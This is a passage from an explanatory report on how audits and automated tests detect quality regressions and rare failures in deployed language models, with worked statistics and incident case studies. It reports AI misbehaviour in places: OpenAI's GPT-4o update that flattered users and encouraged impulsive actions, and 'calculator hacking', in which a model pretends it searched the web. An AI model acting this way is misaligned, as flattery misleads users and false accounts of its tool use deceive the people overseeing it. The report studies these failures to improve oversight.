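The terms were also not ideal, because Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept all their conclusions. Readers know this only because METR disclosed it. A company with a veto could also suppress an unfavourable review, so the published reviews might be more favourable than the full set.

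METR got better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The two reviews dealt with different risks, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access changed the verdict. The October reviewers could probably have said more with the same data.

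### New York's annual bias audits

Anthropic chose to have its report reviewed, but some other audits are required by law. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes New York City's Local Law 144 as one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of any algorithmic system. The law covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, an employer must commission an independent audit every year, post a summary on its website and give candidates at least 10 business days' notice before using the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with penalties starting at $500.

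The auditor's main task is to calculate the tool's selection rate, the share of people it selects, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group to get its impact ratio. For example, if a tool recommends 200 of 500 men (40%) and 120 of 400 women (30%), the impact ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 can meet the audit requirement by publishing it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

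An auditor can do all this from a spreadsheet, without interviewing anyone or asking why the tool prefers some applicants. So although it is called an audit, it is more like a fixed test that an outsider runs once a year than an open-ended examination by people.

Many employers don't seem to publish even that much. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

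The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An outsider can't tell whether an employer posted nothing because it concluded that its tool falls outside the law or because it ignored the law. The paper's title calls this "null compliance."

The regulator has also had trouble telling them apart. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one. A single company may account for more than one of the 17, but the gap still suggests that the department did not check thoroughly.

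The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Complaints are a poor way to find violations here, because applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department has committed to adopting most of them (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

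### Europe's annual platform audits

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires much more of auditors. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce risks to society from its service. These include risks from algorithms, such as the systems that decide which posts people see.

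The Act makes several of the audit stages compulsory. The company must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their oral and written questions. The audit report must describe the auditors' methods and main findings and include an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the auditors must recommend specific measures and a timetable. Within one month, the company must report how it will carry out the recommendations, or justify refusing and explain what it will do instead. It must also publish the audit report, but can remove confidential information from the public version.

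Article 37 also sets rules for auditors' independence. An auditing organisation can't have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and it must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same company under the Act for more than 10 years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditors also need proven expertise in risk management and technical competence in algorithms. The company still chooses and pays its auditors, so they still have some reason to please it.

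### The White House accord

For frontier AI, the United States has so far relied on a promise, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved.

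This arrangement would combine continuous monitoring with outside human judgement and give auditors someone to report to besides the managers whose work they review. But it is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) describes the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord also doesn't define the qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Customers could then mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

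Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business if the government or the industry required accreditation. But the gap is real, because the accord has no equivalent to Article 37's rule that a firm cannot audit a platform's controls if it recently helped design them.

Eight months before the accord, Brundage and colleagues proposed disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms, and standard contract terms that would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. They also proposed a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

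## How soon each method detects a regression

The one-token probe that Chauvin and colleagues ran every hour can detect a change in a model within about a day. Finding out whether the answers got worse takes many more tests, so a suite that runs daily may still need weeks to collect enough results. Auditors might recognise the same fault within hours of starting, but it could have been there for months by then.

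### How many tests a small drop takes

MarginLab's tracker runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. If a regression lowered the normal pass rate from 58% to 54%, the average number of tasks passed each day would fall from 29 to 27. But the daily count commonly varies by three or four tasks even when nothing is wrong, so one day's score can't reveal that drop.

To calculate how many runs are enough, a tester first chooses two error rates. The significance level is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5%. Power is the chance of an alarm when the drop is real, often 80%. If p₀ is the old pass rate and p₁ the new one, the number of runs needed is roughly

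n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

The square roots measure how much single results vary, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the bell curve for 5% significance and 80% power. For a drop from 58% to 54%,

n = [(1.96 × 0.494 + 0.84 × 0.498) / 0.04]² ≈ 1,200,

which is 24 days of testing at 50 runs a day. A drop half as large needs four times as many runs, so two points would take more than three months. The formula also treats the 58% as known. If the tester has to estimate it, the comparison needs about 2,400 runs from before the change and 2,400 from after it.

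*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the tracker's own thresholds for a significant change in score. They are about 13.8 points for a day, 4.8 points for a week (350 runs) and 2.3 points for four weeks (1,400 runs). A four-point drop is therefore nearly impossible to detect in a day and easy to miss in a week.

In late January 2026, the tracker flagged a drop of about this size, from 58% to 54% over a month. An engineer on the Claude Code team replied that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the software around the model on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. That fault can't explain the whole drop, because two bad days would lower a 30-day average by four points only if the pass rate on those days fell by 60 points, from 58% to below zero. The rest could be chance, or a cause that nobody has identified.

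More runs would help but would cost more. One of the researchers behind SWE-bench, the family of coding tests that the tracker draws on, suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Even five times a day gives 1,500 runs, enough to detect a four-point drop in one day.

The formula may also overestimate the wait when the tasks stay the same. Suppose 20 of the 50 tasks always pass, 12 always fail and 18 pass half the time. The average is still 29, but only those 18 add noise, so the wait shrinks from 24 days to roughly 10.

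Teams that can run the old and new versions on the same inputs can do better still, because only the inputs where one version passes and the other fails carry any information about the difference. If the versions disagree in this way on 5% of inputs, detecting a two-point drop takes about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05 / 0.02² = 980 inputs.

With separate samples and a pass rate near 58%, detecting a two-point drop would take about 9,600 inputs for each version. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) reports a test of a method that runs both versions on the same inputs. The researchers planted regressions of two points or more in 660 streams of test data, and the method raised an alarm in 651 of them within 5,000 inputs, with a median of 964. It raised no false alarms in 2,406 streams where the new version was no worse. GDS could use such a method before updating GOV.UK Chat, but MarginLab can't, because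 it has no way to run last month's Claude Code service beside today's.

### False alarms and the CUSUM chart

A 5% significance level sounds strict, but it applies to each test. Someone who tests every day for a year, with nothing wrong, should expect

365 × 0.05 ≈ 18 false alarms.

About half of these would be apparent improvements, which still leaves a false report of decline about every six weeks. An engineer who has investigated several false reports will probably stop investigating new ones.

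A stricter daily alarm threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. If the tracker raised an alarm only when 19 or fewer tasks passed, false alarms would occur about once a year, but a real drop to 54% would take about two months to trigger one. Because this rule judges each day separately, it ignores the combined evidence of ten slightly bad days in a row.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds those days together. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends monitoring deployed language models with this family of methods, which goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on continuous inspection. For the tracker, the running total C on day t could be

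C(today) = max(0, C(yesterday) + 28 − tasks passed today).

The 28 is halfway between the 29 passes expected on a normal day and the 27 expected after a four-point drop. While the system is healthy, the total tends to fall by one a day, and the "max" stops it at zero. Without that floor, a good month would build up credit that could hide a later decline. After the regression, the total tends to rise by one a day, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a fixed limit, here 22. In this invented run, the regression begins on day 4:

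| Day | Tasks passed | 28 − passed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | +3 | 3 |
| 5 | 27 | +1 | 4 |
| 6 | 24 | +4 | 8 |
| 7 | 29 | −1 | 7 |
| 8 | 23 | +5 | 12 |
| 9 | 26 | +2 | 14 |
| 10 | 24 | +4 | 18 |
| 11 | 27 | +1 | 19 |
| 12 | 25 | +3 | 22 (alarm) |

No day here has 22 or fewer passes, so none trips the 13.8-point daily threshold. The regression in the table is worse than four points, so the alarm comes fairly soon. With a limit of 22, a standard approximation gives an average of one false alarm a year. A drop to 54% takes about 20 days to detect on average, and a drop to 44% takes about four.

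The tester chooses the limit, and a lower one would detect regressions sooner but raise more false alarms. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) sets out the theory behind the method. For a given average time between false alarms, CUSUM gives the shortest worst-case expected delay, at least as that time becomes very long. The proof requires the daily scores to come from the right probability model, and with other scores the method is only close to the best. For a drop from 58% to 54%, the halfway mark of 28 is almost exactly the value the theory gives. A tester who expects larger drops should choose a lower mark.

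CUSUM can't correct for a baseline that already includes the regression. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of sequential alarms on long interactions in which quality began to decline at the first turn, before any reference period. In one replay, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best configuration detected only 6.7% of the changes, barely more than chance. A team that starts its chart after a faulty release has the same problem, because the fault will be part of the baseline.

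### Faults that affect few requests

An average is especially slow to reveal a fault that affects only a small share of requests. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose (these success rates are invented) that the affected requests went from a 90% success rate to 50%. The overall rate would drop by

0.008 × 40 = 0.32 percentage points,

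from 90% to 89.68%. Using the same error rates as before, and comparing a sample from before the fault with one from after it, the number of tests needed on each side is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0032² ≈ 138,000.

No realistic test suite contains as many as 140,000 conversations. A company with 20,000 conversations a day would need a week to collect that many after the fault began, even if it graded every one, and almost two years if it graded a 1% sample.

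The number of tests needed falls quickly as the fault affects more requests. If 16% of requests are affected, the drop is 20 times as large and the comparison needs about 1/400 as many tests, or a few hundred on each side. Testing only the affected requests helps even more, since around 20 on each side would usually reveal a drop from 90% to 50%. This is the statistical reason to score each topic, server type and model version separately. In a small trial, Chishti and colleagues found that tests aimed at particular risks could uncover regressions that overall scores missed. But the team has to guess the right division beforehand. Splitting scores by topic, for example, reveals very little about a fault that depends on which server answered.

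Some users can encounter such a fault repeatedly even when it is rare across all requests. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Eight poor answers in an afternoon give a user much stronger evidence of a fault than testers get by sampling one request from each of a thousand conversations.

### How long a fault waits for an audit

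For an audit, the calendar usually matters more than sample size. Suppose auditors come every T months, and a regression begins s months after their last visit. It then waits T − s months for the next one. If it is equally likely to begin at any point in the interval, the average of s is T/2, and so is the average wait. Adding R months for the auditors to do their work and report gives

average delay = T/2 + R.

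With an annual audit that takes two months, a regression goes unreported for eight months on average and 14 at worst. Quarterly audits of the same length would cut the average to three and a half months, two of which are the audit itself. The delay may be shorter in practice, because auditors can warn the company as soon as they find something serious.

This assumes that the auditors find every regression present when they visit. If they find it with probability q each time, they will miss it (1 − q)/q times on average before they succeed, and each miss adds another interval:

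average delay = T/2 + T(1 − q)/q + R.

At q = 50%, the average for the annual audit rises from eight months to 20.

Brief faults can begin and end between audits. A fault that lasts 30 days has about an 8% chance of being present on the date of an annual audit, and one that lasts four days has about a 1% chance. Auditors may still find traces of these faults in stored conversations and incident reports, and work out why nobody acted sooner, but only after users have received the bad answers.

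Scheduled automated tests follow the same rule, but with T measured in hours. A nightly suite adds an average wait of only 12 hours, so nearly all of its delay comes from collecting enough evidence. That may take a single night if the fault is severe and affects most requests. A nightly suite might do no better than an annual audit at detecting a fault like the 0.8% routing error, and both might miss it.

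### What happened in three well-documented cases

OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually detailed accounts of seven faults or bad decisions, in three groups. The table shows how long each one was live. That time is longer than the detection delay because it includes diagnosis and repair.

| Change | Began | Withdrawn or fixed | Days live | Who or what it affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 28–29 April | 4–5 | GPT-4o users in ChatGPT, after a two-day rollout |
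| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 30 or more | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted Claude output | 25 August 2025 | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) | 3–8 | No share published |
| Error in how Claude's software picked tokens | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9–18 | No share published |
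| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Users who kept the default setting |
| Claude Code discarding its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write shorter replies in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | No share published |

Most of these faults would have ended before an annual audit began. None of the companies' accounts credits an audit with finding one.

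### The update that testers thought felt wrong

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them, a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may have favoured agreeable answers.

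Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed evaluations, and real users in a small A/B test (similar to a canary release) seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because the evaluation and A/B test results were positive.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early use and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday, about three days after the rollout began, the company had recognised that something was wrong. Engineers changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a few days exposed many people to the problem.

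Sample-size formulas apply only when the score measures the right thing, so a larger A/B test would not have helped OpenAI. Users liked being flattered, at least at first, and more data would have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The testers' doubts are good evidence for human judgement but weaker evidence for periodic audits, because these employees examined each new model before launch and did not have to wait for a scheduled audit. They also had no authority to stop the release. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches based on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good, and that it is adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

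### The serving faults that looked like random complaints

Anthropic's 2025 faults were in the software and hardware that ran its models. Besides the routing error, a misconfiguration occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or write obvious syntax errors in code. The token-selection error came from a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip. The error could exclude the most likely next token, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes.

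Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the routing error began. On 29 August, a routine change to how servers shared the load sent many more requests to the wrong machines. Complaints spiked the same day, but staff didn't immediately connect the spike to the change.

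Anthropic was already using benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and canary releases. Its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The compiler fault could also make a prompt fail on one request and work on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong unless users had submitted them as feedback.

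One fault was discovered much sooner on some models than on others. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's notice that Claude Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August. Those dates match the period of corrupted output, which continued on Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic did not add Opus 3 to the list of affected models until 12 September, according to *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident.

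In response, the company developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that users reach. Tests run on a separate, correctly configured server would miss a routing error, however often they ran.

### Three changes to Claude Code at once

Claude Code's problems in 2026 came from three changes to the product around the model. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. Complaints about the changes overlapped, so fixing one change would not have stopped them.

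Anthropic deliberately reduced the default reasoning effort because users had complained that the tool spent so long reasoning that it seemed frozen. Its tests showed slightly lower intelligence at the medium setting and much shorter waits for most tasks, and the company judged this a good trade. Users disagreed soon after the release, and Anthropic reversed the change 34 days after making it. Faster testing wouldn't have prevented this regression, because the tests had already detected the loss. The company didn't have a good idea of how much its users would mind.

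A software bug caused Claude Code to discard its record of why it had made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away, but the software kept clearing it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and employees' own use of the product failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

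Anthropic tested the instruction to give shorter replies for several weeks before releasing it and saw no regression. During the later investigation, staff removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points, a tracker running 50 tasks a day would need about 40 days to detect it, and the instruction was live for four days. Testing more broadly mattered more here than testing more often, since weeks of narrower tests had missed the drop.

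Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, within days of the first change. But at first, neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems. The company says it was able to find and fix them because users submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

One user with unusually good records, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code sessions from January to early April, Rentier Digital reports. The median length of Claude's visible reasoning fell from 2,200 characters in January to 600 in March, and the number of files it read before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that a setting introduced in February hid reasoning from the interface without reducing it. That may account for some of the drop in visible reasoning. It doesn't obviously explain why Claude read fewer files,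 although a change in the user's projects could have contributed.

MarginLab's tracker was running throughout this period, but its results are inconclusive. A summary page, *Claude Regressions*, reports that the tracker's average fell from 57% to 55% after March. At 50 tasks a day, it takes about three months to distinguish a two-point drop from chance, and all three changes began and ended in less than seven weeks.

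### Later episodes in 2026

In May, two bugs degraded OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's programming assistant. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) reports that the head of Codex acknowledged the bugs on 15 May, said they had been active for the previous 48 hours, and announced the next day that they were fixed. Users had been complaining about quality, but it is unclear how much their complaints helped to find these bugs.

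Faults with obvious symptoms tend to be fixed sooner. On 14 August, GPT-5.6 Terra began returning incomplete or malformed answers to some customers, and OpenAI resolved the problem in about 11 hours, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). A program can recognise a malformed answer without knowing the correct one, and a user can recognise it at a glance.

A subtler fault appeared a few days later, when some ChatGPT subscribers who had selected GPT-5.6 received answers from the smaller GPT-5.5-mini. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the interface still displayed the larger model's name. Users dated the start to around 19 or 20 August. By 23 August, one had found server data showing that a request for GPT-5.6 had gone to the smaller model, and posted the details in *Possible GPT-5.6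 Sol routing mismatch* (2026). The same user last saw the problem on 26 August. According to another user, in *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, OpenAI acknowledged that the error had affected about 3% of turns on its Pro and Thinking options and said it had fixed it. The user said that other problems remained.

Software can detect this fault without a statistical test by comparing the model a user requested with the model that answered. A single unexplained mismatch is enough to start an investigation. But someone who looks only at average quality has to find a 3% fault among the ordinary variation in answers.

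Other apparent declines remain unexplained. *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, an undated 2026 post by Brown, reports a Claude Code pass rate of about 52%, against a baseline of 65%. Brown calls the drop significant and suggests several possible causes, but Anthropic has not confirmed any of them. Brown doesn't make clear whether 52% is one day's score or a weekly average. On 50 tasks, a single day's score of 52% would be of borderline statistical significance, and 95 daily tests at the 5% significance level should produce about five false alarms even without a real decline. A weekly average of 52% would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Brown also sells a service for switching between models, and so has a commercial interest in the finding.

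### Regressions that nobody publishes

These cases underrepresent the regressions that automated tests catch, because companies mostly write postmortems about faults that reached users, which tests before release had failed to stop. If a company's tests blocked 95 bad changes in a year and missed five that users then reported, the public record would contain only those five.

Anthropic's 2025 postmortem describes a kind of fault that rarely becomes public. In December 2024, its engineers discovered that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. Anthropic disclosed this nine months later because removing the workaround had exposed a compiler fault. Otherwise, outsiders would probably never have heard of it.

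The record also overstates how well users detect regressions, because it leaves out most of their false alarms. Willison notes that complaints about models secretly getting worse often prove unfounded. Expectations rise, people try harder tasks, and a run of bad luck can feel like a decline. Part of Anthropic's difficulty in early August 2025 was that reports of real problems looked just like the usual complaints. Nobody has published the share of such complaints that turn out to be right, so users' false-alarm rate is unknown, while a CUSUM chart's can be set in advance.

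Some regressions probably go undetected. A fault that slightly worsens answers for a small group of users may end with the next routine update, before there is enough evidence for a test to flag it or for anyone to complain.

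## What each method covers and what it misses

Coverage can mean how many cases a method examines, how many kinds of failure it looks for, or how much it reveals about the company behind the model. A nightly run of 10,000 tax questions covers many cases but only one subject, and it reveals nothing about the company. An auditor who spends a week with the team may read only 400 conversations, but can notice a kind of failure nobody had listed and ask why nobody opened an alert.

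Automated tests cover more cases than human audits, but audits cover the organisation better, provided the auditors have enough access. It is less clear which method finds more kinds of failure.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an assistant passes all 10,000 of its tests. Its failure rate could be zero, or it could be low enough that 10,000 tests happened to miss every failure. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

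(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this result the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, an assistant that gets 100 million requests a day (an illustrative figure) would fail 30,000 times a day.

An auditor who reads 400 conversations and finds no failures can rule out only failure rates above 0.75%, or 750,000 failures a day. Automated testing can rule out much lower rates, but it can't come close to certainty either. Ruling out more than one failure a day would take 300 million tests without a failure, as many conversations as the assistant handles in three days. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that with more than a billion people running AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could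 happen many times.

### Independent and representative tests

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests are really 100 questions, each asked 100 times. If the assistant's success depends entirely on the question, the repeats add nothing, and the limit is 3/100, or 3%, instead of 0.03%. In practice, the limit will fall between these two figures, because chance plays some part in each reply.

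Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A thousand harmless answers to one wording are therefore weak evidence that the model will answer another wording safely.

Asking each question only once can miss harmful answers that a model gives rarely. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. Some of that increase could be grader error, since a grader that wrongly flagged an average of one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag 63% of the requests at least once. But Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9% with the same grader, so grader error probably isn't the main explanation.

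The tests also have to resemble what users send. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, sent Llama-3.1-8B 75 harmful requests in English and got no unsafe responses. By the rule of three, the failure rate for such requests should be no higher than about 4%. The same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe responses out of 375, or 9.3%. The 4% limit may well hold for English speakers, but it can't be used to estimate the risk for anyone else. The 9.3% is also uncertain, because software translated the requests and a small model graded the answers, with no native speakers checking them.

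Simulated users can be unrepresentative too. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares simulated customer-service conversations with real ones. In 89% of the real conversations, the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, but only 22.4% of the simulated customers were that brief. Human annotators identified 35 of 50 simulated conversations as simulated. A team could run many such conversations and still learn little about how its assistant handles customers who write only a few words.

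### Estimating failures too rare to see

A developer can sometimes estimate how often a failure will happen before seeing one. A request that gets a good answer today may still have a small chance of getting a bad one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the request's "elicitation probability". They measure it for each request in a sample, then use the highest values to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

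The prediction relies on the worst request's risk rising in a regular pattern as the number of requests grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. Ignoring the minus signs, ten times as many requests shrank the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent is about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and about 1.8 for 100,000. The worst request in 100,000 would then have about a one-in-60 chance of producing a bad answer, even though the developer has never seen one.

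Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. They tested the method mainly on whether Claude models would give out dangerous chemical or biological information. Across all their settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical curve. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer may still be able to tell whether to expect one failure a month or thousands a day.

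The forecasts covered sets of requests at most 1,000 times larger than the sample. Going from 10,000 tests to 100 million requests a day is a factor of 10,000, which is beyond the range Jones and colleagues checked. In most of their experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. They also assumed that future requests would resemble the sample. They suggest using the method for monitoring after release, when a team can keep updating the forecast with recent requests.

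The expensive part is measuring small probabilities in the first place. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They create an altered version of the model that fails much more often, collect its failures, and then correct for how much less likely the original model was to produce each one. For example, if 200 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original was on average 1/4,000 as likely to write them, the estimated rate for the original is

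(200/500) × (1/4,000) = 1 in 10,000.

This gave results similar to ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But it requires access to the model's internals, so only a developer or an auditor with deep access could use it. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one. They repeatedly shift effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure, but they also need the model's internals to identify those answers.

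These methods are least reliable for the rarest failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Y., 2026) warns that they can return an estimate of zero or be consistently biased. A false zero is especially dangerous because it suggests that the failure never happens.

### Tests built from real conversations

A developer with a product already in use can base its tests on real user requests. OpenAI wrote about this approach in 2025 and published a fuller study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), in June 2026. The researchers take a conversation from an earlier model, stop it at one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated process looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. After release, the same graders run on live traffic, so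 the researchers can compare their forecasts with what happened.

One study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to track 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about using a tool. Across three model releases, most forecasts of how often each behaviour would occur were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts were right about the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with seven for forecasts based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

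But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. It did better mainly on the behaviours that changed substantially, which matter most for catching regressions. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this mostly to differences between the test software and the live product, which they say they have since addressed.

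They also found that rates often varied more during a single model's time in use than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A forecast made at release can go out of date while the same model is still in use, so it makes sense to repeat the measurement on recent traffic.

Privacy limits which conversations the tests can include. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, and traffic from programmers' own software and OpenAI's coding assistant. They also left out conversations with attached files for technical reasons. If people save their most sensitive questions for temporary chats, the tests will miss them even with a larger sample. Even within the traffic they could use, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations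 would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

Some companies let even less data out of the live system. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes an assistant for office documents with hundreds of millions of users. A language model inside the protected system classifies each session's characteristics, and only that description leaves the system. The team then generates artificial requests to match the traffic. One set of 450 requests reproduces how common each characteristic is, including the rare ones. This method preserves the mix of requests but not the users' own words, so it could miss a failure that depends on an odd phrase or an unusual combination of characteristics.

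Outside auditors usually can't see private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute. It is a public collection of a million chats that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They had newer models write fresh replies in about 100,000 of those chats. On average, the estimated failure rates were within about a factor of three of the rates in real traffic. The estimates were much worse for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to tool use and longer tasks, with errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. Few people used chatbots that way in 2023, so the public chats contain few examples.

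### Who finds more kinds of failure

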